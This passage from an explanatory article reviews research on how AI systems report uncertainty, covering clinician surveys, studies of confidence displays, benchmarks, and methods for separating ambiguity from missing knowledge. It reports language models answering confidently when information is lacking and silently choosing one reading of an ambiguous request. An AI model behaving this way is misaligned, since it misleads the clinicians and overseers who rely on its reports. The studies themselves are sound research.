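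Raters don't always start from the reasons, though. CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, a question-and-answer page for users of the scheme, suggests that someone who thinks a single small study deserves a "very low" rating could lower the rating three levels for imprecision, or add concerns about bias or unpublished studies, "if that is your judgment of what is appropriate". A rater who follows this advice chooses the rating first and then finds reasons for it.

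### Whether raters agree on the reasons

Naming reasons makes the overall rating more reliable. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) had 25 people rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among ten students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among fifteen members of the group that develops GRADE. The group's members agreed no better than the students when rating by general impression. Everyone used GRADE second, so taking another look may explain part of the improvement, but it probably doesn't explain a doubling.

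Agreement on the individual reasons is much less consistent. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers apply GRADE independently to three reviews. The decimals below are kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is complete. Where one reviewer gave the same answer every time, kappa is undefined, so the table shows the share of ratings on which the two agreed.

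| | Bronchiolitis | Shoulder tendon tears | Pain from hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The reviewers mostly agreed about consistency because they could often rely on a standard statistic for how much results vary between studies. They disagreed about precision because rating it depends on how large an effect must be to matter to patients, and many fields of medicine have no accepted threshold. The 2025 rule about the confidence interval gives raters a clear test, but someone still has to choose that threshold.

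Software tools also identify some reasons for doubt more accurately than others. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of such tools, describes one that scored 0.78 out of 1 at identifying risk of bias and 0.31 at identifying inconsistency. Another was 97% accurate on imprecision and 73% on risk of bias. The two tools' scores aren't directly comparable. A developer who wants an AI system to label its doubts should therefore give each label a test that two people would apply in the same way, and check each label separately, because one can be nearly useless even when the overall score is respectable.

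### What prescribers want to see

GRADE describes the research on a treatment, but an AI system advising on one patient has to report doubts about that case. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs what they would want from an AI agent that prescribes on its own and refers some cases to them. Three quarters were physicians, and most worked in a single university-affiliated hospital system.

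The survey described two kinds of doubtful case without using technical names. One was clinical ambiguity, where several treatments have good support and research doesn't clearly favour any of them. The other was model ignorance, where the agent hasn't seen enough similar patients. About 60% of respondents said the two need fundamentally different approaches to review, another 10% saw minor differences, and 23% would handle both in the same way. They also wanted different things on the screen:

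| Preferred display | Clinical ambiguity | Model ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues had expected clinicians to want no recommendation when the agent is ignorant. Their reason was *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which does the most harm when the advice has no sound basis. Responses shifted that way, but fewer than half of the respondents chose to see no recommendation, and some asked for both displays. The clinicians who still wanted options have a case, because a weak suggestion can be useful to a doctor who knows how weak it is, and hiding all weak suggestions would also hide the ones that are right. Which display is better depends on how well doctors discount a suggestion that comes with a warning, which a survey can't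 measure.

The survey measured preferences, not patient outcomes or the accuracy of decisions. Respondents did not use a working system, and the two scenarios had no right answer. The researchers also told respondents which kind of doubt they were dealing with, whereas a real agent would have to work that out and might be wrong. Most respondents were describing conditions for autonomous prescribing, which they opposed. Support for it reached 23.5% for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to uncomplicated patients, and was 5% or less for any new prescription.

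The same clinicians cared a great deal about the single number. Two thirds would let an AI agent prescribe only if it stopped and asked for review whenever its calibrated confidence fell below a set threshold. They also used a five-point scale to rate how safe agents were compared with one that never asks for review. They gave 3.71 to an agent with calibrated confidence and 2.06 to one with uncalibrated confidence. The second score is below the middle of the scale, which suggests they thought that requesting review based on badly calibrated confidence was less safe than never requesting it.

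### Accuracy on similar patients

A system could warn a doctor about an unfamiliar patient by reporting how often it has been right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two others, 2026) recommends this for physicians, citing an experiment with 272 participants and five conditions. Telling participants the AI's accuracy on similar past cases improved their decisions, but telling them its overall accuracy did not.

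The participants were members of the public, not physicians. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) evidently reported the same experiment a year earlier in *Beyond Predictions*. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online pool of research participants, and asked them to guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. They chose this task partly because, unlike diagnosis, it needs no expertise.

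| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The AI alone got 80% of the 40 cases right. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and the ordinary confidence score helped at least as much as accuracy on similar cases. The abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* leaves this out. The experiment couldn't have distinguished the effects of the two measures very well, because the researchers picked cases for which both were above 80% or both were below it.

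The original results also don't support the later paper's description of the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. For four of the AI's eight errors, the researchers deliberately chose cases where the extra figure was misleadingly high. On these, people who saw either figure were more likely to follow the AI than people who saw only its answer. Those who saw the similar-case figure followed the AI slightly less often than those who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both figures helped with the other four errors, where they were low.

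Behzad and colleagues calculated the figure in a way that limits its use as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the AI would be wrong. Each end point of the tree holds a group of similar people, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for that group. This can reveal groups for which the AI is known to be less accurate. But the tree assigns everyone to a group, including a person unlike anyone in the data, so the display can show a reassuring figure for that person too.

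A hospital could fix this by also showing the count. A doctor who sees "right for 11 of 20 similar patients" can tell that the system is often wrong for such patients, while "right for 2 of 2" is too little evidence to judge by. "No similar patients on record" is the warning doctors most need. The hospital would also have to decide what makes patients similar. A system that matched patients on age and sex but ignored a rare drug could show a high count for someone taking that drug, even if it had no records of anyone else who took it.

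Similar cases can also help working clinicians check an AI's diagnosis. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that shows chest X-rays with the same label as the AI's diagnosis, so that the doctor can compare them with the patient's own. Clinicians became more accurate, particularly radiologists who had little confidence in their own decision. The display doesn't explain the AI's doubt, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the retrieved images should look unlike the patient's, and the doctor can notice this even when the system reports no doubt.

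### How clinicians respond to reports of doubt

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how a plain probability affects clinicians' decisions. They had 28 American professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The participants first worked alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with its probabilities for each diagnosis, and finally with two kinds of marking that showed where the tumour might be. The AI was right 81% of the time.

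When the system's confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. A designer would hope for this caution. When confidence was 90% or more, Rezaeian and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, a drop the researchers attribute to overreliance.

Three limitations weaken this result. The researchers didn't report how often clinicians accepted wrong suggestions, so overreliance is their interpretation of the lower accuracy. The rise in trust at high confidence was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

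The printed statistics also seem to contain an error. From an effect and its *p*-value, one can work out the standard error, which is the amount of statistical noise in the estimate. For trust, agreement and time taken, the standard errors at high and low confidence are almost equal. For accuracy, they differ about thirtyfold:

| | Effect on accuracy | *p*-value | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
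| High confidence | −0.015 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Low confidence | −0.087 | 0.675 | 0.21 |

Swapping either the two *p*-values or the two effects gives standard errors of about 0.036 and 0.037, which match as they do for the other outcomes. Either swap would make the significant drop 8.7 points instead of 1.5. If the effects are in the wrong rows, the harm from high confidence is much larger than reported. If the *p*-values are in the wrong rows, the significant drop was on the low-confidence images, perhaps because they were harder, and the evidence of overreliance disappears. Until someone checks the data, the study is poor support for either view.

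#### Explaining which feature is uncertain

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, went further and tried to show clinicians where the doubt lies. Their method trains the diagnostic model together with a second component that tries to rebuild the patient's data from the model's compressed version of it. Poor rebuilding suggests that the model has seen few patients like this one. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the errors:

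*U* = Σ *w*ⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ|

Here *x*ⱼ is the patient's value for feature *j*, *x̂*ⱼ is the rebuilt value and *w*ⱼ is the feature's share of influence on the prediction. Since *U* is a sum, each feature's term is its contribution to *U*.

In one example, the model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. The total uncertainty is 0.916, of which 0.48 comes from the feature "Smoker". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no answer about smoking wasn't enough and that one needs to know how much the man smokes. A structured report is supposed to prompt this kind of question. But the oncologist had to work out that information was missing. The 0.48 measures how badly the model reconstructed the feature, and a reader with less expertise might have concluded that the record was wrong.

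Wang and colleagues then showed five medical experts nine blood-cell images, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. The model was wrong on six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. The experts next saw a picture highlighting the region that made the model uncertain and said whether it changed their confidence in the prediction. Their confidence tended to rise when the model was right, and to fall when it was wrong and its uncertainty was high.

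The effect was mixed on the three images where the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low. In four of the fifteen responses, the expert became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the explanations were consistent with expert thinking. It would be bad for a patient, however, because a convincing explanation of the model's doubt can also lead a clinician to trust its answer. The study can only suggest that this happens, since it had five experts and no comparison group, and measured confidence instead of final diagnoses.

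#### Misreading the report

Clinicians can also misunderstand a report of uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and shows a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The nurses and shift planners who tried it often misread the intervals and felt less confident in their decisions. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is poor, but not when it comes from misreading a chart. Short explanations of the AI's scheduling advice were popular but did not significantly affect whether planners accepted the advice.

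*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes how doctors can misread the coloured maps that many systems use to mark parts of a scan that need careful attention. The marks often reflect gaps in the model's training, but doctors may take them to mean that the patient's condition is complicated. A doctor who makes this mistake might order more tests when it would be better to ignore the model and read the scan. The article also warns that clinicians often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty and may ignore it.

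None of these experiments compared the diagnoses of clinicians given only a probability with those of clinicians given the same probability and the source of the uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues likewise note that nobody has examined whether clinicians act on the distinction when an AI system refers a case to them. A useful trial would label some cases with the wrong source to measure how much harm this does. It would also record which tests the clinicians order, since a label could prevent an unnecessary scan without changing the final diagnosis.

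### Models that answer when information is missing

A system can't report a gap in the patient's record unless it detects the gap. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, one radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five language models for this weakness, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The newest model was GPT-5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

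They first added warnings to the questions, ranging from a note that some details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. The models' stated confidence barely changed. GPT-5's average fell from 80.9% without a warning to 79.8% with the strongest one, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. The stated confidence of Mistral 7B, a small open model, stayed at 97% or above, although it got half of the questions wrong.

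Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take in uncertainty, but keeping the same confidence was reasonable because the warning was false. Nothing had been removed from the questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered slightly more of them correctly with the strongest warning than without one. A doctor wants confidence to fall when information such as a blood test is missing, rather than whenever a standard disclaimer appears above the case.

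In a second test, they removed the correct answer from the options and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
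| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

All five models usually picked a wrong diagnosis or treatment instead. This test doesn't really measure how models handle missing information either, because the question still contained every clinical detail and lacked only the correct answer option. The accurate response would have been "none of these" rather than "insufficient information".

GPT-5's results slightly favour reporting a single confidence number. Its average confidence was about 12 points lower than on the original questions, and it was wrong with high confidence less than half as often as GPT-4o. A hospital that reviewed every answer with confidence below 80% would have caught most of GPT-5's errors. A doctor who saw only the models' choices would think GPT-5 less cautious than GPT-4o, because it chose the "insufficient information" option only half as often.

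A better benchmark would test reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately. To test the first, researchers could delete a decisive test result from a case and check whether the model's output includes a request for that result, then restore it and check whether the model's confidence rises. To test the second, they could use complete cases on which panels of specialists disagree and check whether the model's probabilities resemble the split in the panel. A model that reported "missing information" for both would fail, even if its overall confidence was perfectly calibrated.

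### What regulators require

American regulators mostly ask how a system performs on average. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the draft guidance on medical devices with AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in January 2025 relies on overall accuracy, results for subgroups of patients and model cards, which are standard summaries of how a system works and was tested. They also write that current rules don't require a calibrated confidence for each case or a statement of where the doubt comes from. The draft assumes that a human will interpret the output and make the clinical decision. In January 2026, the FDA clarified which decision-support software it regulates as a medical device, and autonomous agents are included.

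Lawmakers are already considering systems without that human. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber, and Utah is running a trial in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. The FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service when LaRocco and colleagues wrote.

Professional guidance goes a little further. *PRIME 2.0*, a voluntary checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty and recommends presenting model uncertainty in forms that clinicians can interpret, such as confidence intervals and risk thresholds.

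LaRocco and colleagues want regulators to require both calibrated confidence and the source of the uncertainty for every case. One reason they give is that regulators need the source to monitor a model over time. Only the uncertainty due to the model's ignorance should shrink as it learns from more patients, so a regulator who sees just the total can't tell whether the model is getting worse or its patients are getting harder to treat.

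Their other argument concerns blame. If an ambiguous case goes badly, they think responsibility rests more naturally with the clinician who made the final choice, but if the model lacked the relevant knowledge, it rests more naturally with the developer. Their survey didn't test this, because its questions about harm to patients varied how confident the agent was and whether it asked for review, but not why it was unsure. It did find that the number alone affects blame. When a clinician had reviewed and approved a prescription that then harmed the patient, respondents held the clinician slightly less responsible (by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5) if the agent had been highly confident.

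A rule that assigned blame by the source of the uncertainty would also give developers a reason to have their systems describe ignorance as clinical ambiguity. Regulators could guard against this by sending a sample of the "ambiguous" cases to independent clinicians. If nearly all of them chose the same treatment, the case was probably not ambiguous, and the label had shifted the developer's responsibility onto the doctor.

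## Can the sources of a model's uncertainty be told apart?

A label such as "clinical ambiguity" or "missing fact" helps an overseer only if it is usually right. In the database example, a label that replaces one of two checks has to be right more than about 71% of the time. Researchers have tried to identify the source of a model's uncertainty from disagreement between several models, from how answers change when the question changes, and from patterns of activity inside a single model.

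### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard method uses an *ensemble*, a group of models that learned from the same data but ended up slightly different, for example because their training started from different random settings. Each model gives its own probabilities for the possible answers, and the ensemble's prediction is their average. The entropy of that average splits into two parts:

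H(average prediction) = average of the models' own entropies + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The entropies of the individual models count as aleatoric uncertainty, because they measure the uncertainty that remains in each model's predictions under a single view of the data. The *mutual information* measures how much the models' predictions differ. It counts as epistemic uncertainty, because models that had learned enough from the data should make the same predictions.

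Suppose two ensembles of two models both give the deletion a 70% chance of being right:

| Ensemble | The models' probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% and 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | 90% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In ensemble B, the 90% model has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the 50% model has 1 bit. Their average entropy is 0.73 bits, and the remaining 0.15 of the 0.88-bit total comes from disagreement between the models. If seven of ten models gave a 100% probability that the deletion was right and three gave 0%, the average probability would again be 70%, but all 0.88 bits would be epistemic.

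Even a perfect calculation of these two parts wouldn't give the engineer the right labels. If the query log isn't in the agent's input, it isn't in the input of any model in the ensemble either, and all the models may reasonably output 70%. The formula then counts the uncertainty from the missing log as aleatoric, as in ensemble A, although the engineer could pull the log in five minutes. An ambiguous request could produce the same figures. If all the models misread a dependency in the same way, they agree, and the epistemic part is again zero. The mutual information only measures uncertainty that another training run might have resolved differently.

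### Estimates that rise and fall together

The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty in image recognition, twelve of which produce the spread of predictions that the formula needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. (Kirchhof and colleagues later quoted the range as 0.8 to 0.999.) On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Sorting the photographs by epistemic uncertainty would give nearly the same order as sorting them by aleatoric uncertainty.

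Some correlation is legitimate, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs and models therefore also learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that two unrelated measures, one good at detecting unfamiliar images and the other at detecting ambiguous ones, had a correlation of only 0.15. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore be separated much more cleanly on these photographs than the formula separates them.

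The formula probably separates the two parts poorly because it calculates both from the same probabilities. When every model's probability is close to 100%, each model has little entropy and the models can't disagree much, so both parts are small. Closer to 50%, both parts can be larger.

Later work has questioned whether correlation is the right test. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes de Jong and colleagues' argument that even good estimates will be highly correlated if the ambiguous cases in a dataset are also the unfamiliar ones. They prefer to test whether each estimate ignores the kind of uncertainty it isn't meant to measure. Some models fail this test badly too. The paper reports a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. This is discouraging for language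 models, since engineers nearly always start from a pretrained one.

The number of models also limits how much epistemic uncertainty can be measured. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of a random choice among the models, so the epistemic part is at most 1 bit with two models and 2.3 bits with five, however large the actual epistemic uncertainty is. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) works out which combinations of the two parts a finite ensemble can produce. It connects them to *epistemic collapse*, in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrinks even though the gaps in the training data remain. It also cites tests in which methods that separated the two kinds of uncertainty on simulated data did not consistently do so on real data.

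Researchers have responded in two ways, one of which is to build better tests. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released 13 partly artificial datasets for which they can calculate the true uncertainty of each kind, so researchers don't have to use human disagreement as a stand-in. They note that neither kind has a universally accepted definition, so a method may do well under one definition and badly under another.

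The other response is to stop deriving both estimates from one set of predictions. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict the model's errors and another to predict where human labellers disagree. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested whether such a separation affects what an overseer should do. Its models first predict simple concepts and then use them to reach an answer. The researchers corrected the concepts with the highest epistemic uncertainty, those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty, or a random selection. The two estimates were highest for different concepts, and correcting each set had different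 effects.

This approach needs data that show which cases are ambiguous. In the concept experiments, the aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only when the training data included several people's labels. A company could collect such data by having three engineers read each old request and each record which table they think it refers to. That would be a lot of work, but it would give the ambiguity score its own supporting evidence.

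### Changing one thing at a time

To find the source of a language model's uncertainty, researchers vary one part of the process, hold the rest fixed, and see how far the answers spread. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, do this with three parts:

- *Input ambiguity*: another model writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each of them once, always choosing the likeliest next word.
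- *Knowledge gaps*: five versions of the model, each with a small set of extra weights trained from a different random start, answer the original question once.
- *Decoding randomness*: one model answers the original question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

Each measure is the entropy of the five answers, grouped by meaning and weighted by the probability the model gave them. Taparia and colleagues suggest asking a clarifying question when the uncertainty comes from ambiguity, running a search when it comes from a knowledge gap, and changing the sampling settings when it comes from decoding randomness.

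They tested the measures on TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Paraphrases | Model versions | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
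| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

Paraphrases and repeated sampling both helped predict errors on factual questions, and they worked better together. The model was wrong 17% of the time when both measures were low and 83% of the time when both were high. The knowledge measure predicted errors no better than chance on TriviaQA, where missing knowledge should be the main cause of error. The five versions of the model may have been too similar, because each was the same base model with a small add-on trained for one pass through the data. In that case they would repeat the same wrong answer, as in epistemic collapse.

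The maths results are hard to interpret. The calibration errors on GSM8K are between 0.81 and 0.93, which is possible only if the models failed nearly every problem while appearing certain or solved nearly every problem while appearing very unsure. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the models reasoned confidently to wrong answers, but neither case is plausible for models that usually do well on school maths. The marking may be at fault, since the paper describes two different rules for marking an answer right, one based on shared words and the other on shared meaning.

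#### What the paraphrase test measures

These results show how well each measure predicts a wrong answer, not whether its name is accurate. "Input ambiguity" is a doubtful name for the paraphrase measure, because a faithful paraphrase can keep the ambiguity of the original. For example, "the outdated table of orders" fits both tables, just as "the old orders table" does. If the agent picks the same table for every paraphrase, the measure is zero even though the request is ambiguous.

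The measure can also be high when the question is clear. Taparia and colleagues illustrate the measure with a question about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993. The composer, country and exact date leave little room for a second reading, yet the question scored 0.72 for ambiguity, which is about the entropy of a four-to-one split in the answers. The model's weak memory of the answer is a more likely cause than the wording of the question.

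Clarifications are a better test than paraphrases. Taparia and colleagues describe a method by Hou and colleagues (2024) in which a model writes clarified versions of a request and answers each one. For the deletion, each clarified version would name one of the two tables. If the agent is sure what to do under each version but its actions differ between them, the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the request. The method only works if the model notices that a second table fits, so it misses any ambiguity the model overlooks.

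Even a person sometimes can't tell which source the uncertainty comes from. Gemma 3 consistently answered *The Gangster* when asked for Walter Matthau's first movie, while the dataset's answer is *The Kentuckian*. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the question may be ambiguous, since "first movie" could mean a first credited role or a first appearance on screen, or that the model may not know the facts. They concede that the sources overlap, since an ambiguous question can also make repeated samples vary. They also don't claim that the three measures add up to the total.

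Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, attribute the overlap to the order in which a model works. The request and the model's weights determine the probabilities of the next word, and those probabilities and the sampling settings determine the text. Uncertainty from the request or the weights therefore reappears in the later stages. Measuring only how much the final answers vary captures the combined effect, without showing at which stage the uncertainty began.

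### The same score for different doubts

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests what happens to ordinary confidence scores when researchers control the source of uncertainty. Each of its 539 sets contains three versions of one question. The first has a single right answer, so the model can fail only through lack of knowledge. The second has several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out an essential detail, so nobody can answer it without asking for clarification. For example, it may ask which language "mainly spoken in that region" India officially recognises, without naming the region.

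GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked every one. GPT-5 was bad at writing ambiguous questions. Of its 592 drafts, the students edited 218 and rejected 26, often because the question still had an obvious reading or had become too vague to mean anything.

#### The rejection score

The researchers then tried 16 confidence measures on five models. They graded each measure by its *prediction rejection ratio*, which shows how much better the remaining answers become as a reviewer throws out the most uncertain ones:

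(area for the measure − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

Each area lies under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of answers thrown out, up to 75%. A score of 1 means the measure removes all the wrong answers first, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and the reviewer rejects none, one, two and then three of them. With perfect rejection, the accuracy of the remaining answers is 50%, 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 79%. With random rejection, it stays at 50% on average. If a measure ranks the answers, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right, the accuracies are 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. Using these averages in place of the areas, the measure's score is (67 − 50) / (79 − 50), or about 0.57.

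The table gives the average scores of five of the 16 measures across the five models:

| | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
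| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the samples' meanings, and *semantic density* measures how much of the probability lies close to the model's main answer. On average, all 16 measures did best on questions with one right answer. The score for verbalized confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262, when several answers were valid. It fell to 0.422 when the researchers mixed in ambiguous questions.

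The averages don't show how much the models differed. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.855 on questions with one right answer, far ahead of any other measure, but only 0.295 when questions had several valid answers and 0.305 when ambiguous questions were mixed in. For Llama 3.3 (70B), the score for stated confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076 with several valid answers. With ambiguous questions mixed in, it was 0.530, the best of the 16 measures, so some models' stated confidence does seem to reflect whether a question is incomplete. These models are now old, but in a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, scores also fell as more sources of uncertainty were added.

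#### Why variety raises the scores and ambiguity lowers them

A model asked to name a desert animal may know eight equally good answers and give each a probability of 1/8. The standard measure of uncertainty, −log *p*, is then 3 bits, although every answer is right. It is also 3 bits when a model doesn't know the answer to a question and guesses evenly among eight names. Repeated samples differ either way, so checking whether they agree doesn't distinguish the two cases. In general, *N* equally likely valid answers add log *N* to the apparent uncertainty.

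This explains why, oddly, a few measures did slightly better on questions with several valid answers than on questions with one for the smaller models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (14B). The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one desert animal and name it every time. A model that knew several would look less sure because its answers would vary.

When a question is ambiguous, the model usually picks one reading without mentioning it and answers confidently. If it picks the same reading every time, its sampled answers agree and their words have high probabilities. Uncertainty scores were therefore lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model simply got wrong. A reviewer who started with the most uncertain answers would reach the ambiguous ones late, although these are the easiest to fix.

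The models produced clarifying questions in at most 3.5% of cases, and three of the five produced none. The prompt probably lowered these rates by instructing the models to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer". But those instructions don't explain why the scores fell when there were several valid answers, since nothing needed clarifying in those cases.

The researchers knew the source of the model's uncertainty in each case because they had created it. An overseer sees only one question and one score, and can't tell from the score whether the model doesn't know the answer or knows several valid ones. An agent could help identify the source by listing the valid answers it knows and the possible readings of the request. Uncertainty spread across eight valid answers is harmless, but if two readings lead to different tables, the agent should ask which one is meant.

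### Directions inside the model

A model's internal state at each word is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Researchers often find that moving this point in a particular direction changes a particular feature of the output, such as its tone. If ambiguity and missing information each had their own direction, an overseer could identify the source of the model's uncertainty from its internal state, without asking the model or running it again.

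In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built four such directions, for *ambiguity*, *incompleteness*, *conflicting evidence* and *general uncertainty*. They started with published lists of 61 words that express doubt and 348 that express certainty, and used a small language model to sort them into the four categories. For example, "unclear" and "confusing" went under ambiguity, and "unknown" and "unexplained" under incompleteness. For each word, a tool called the J-lens estimated the direction of change in the internal state that would make the model more likely to produce it. Within each category, they averaged the directions for the doubtful words and subtracted the average for the certain ones. They then adjusted the four results to be at right angles to each other.

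The method gives every word in the model's reasoning a score for each category. The researchers combined the scores at the end of the reasoning with the average entropy of the next-word probabilities into one overall measure. Across four benchmarks and three models from 2025 and 2026, this measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.696 for the best of twelve other methods. On Gemma 4, it worked equally well on the 77% of reasoning texts that contained none of the 61 words expressing doubt, so it wasn't just detecting those words.

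#### Whether the four categories are real

Braun and colleagues also checked whether the model distinguishes the categories. For each category, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that were identical except that only one had the problem. In one ambiguity pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. One prompt says that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity, and the other says that the morning van was. None of the prompts contained words like "ambiguous", yet "ambiguous" was the second-closest of 248,320 vocabulary items to the difference between the model's internal states, and "ambiguity" was the fifth. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" came second.

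This is good evidence that the model registers something specific about each problem. But the directions from the paired prompts overlap a great deal. The pairwise similarities between the directions for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Much of what they capture may be a shared signal that something is wrong with the question. The researchers set the directions in the final method at right angles, so those don't overlap, but this doesn't separate the underlying kinds of uncertainty.

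The researchers then added each direction to the internal state of one model, Qwen3.5, as it read a question or reasoned about it. The model hesitated and became less confident, even on simple questions. The directions therefore influence what the model writes. A high ambiguity score in normal use still might not come from an ambiguous request, since doubt about a fact could raise the same score.

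One of their examples shows what a reliable label could add. A train ticket is half price for passengers under 16, and Sam's ticket cost £14. When asked for the full fare, Qwen3.5 assumed that Sam was under 16 and answered £28. An overseer would benefit from an "incompleteness" warning at the point where the model made that assumption. The evidence that the labels are right consists of word lists, paired prompts and examples like this one. The large tests measure error prediction instead.

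#### A direction for ambiguity alone

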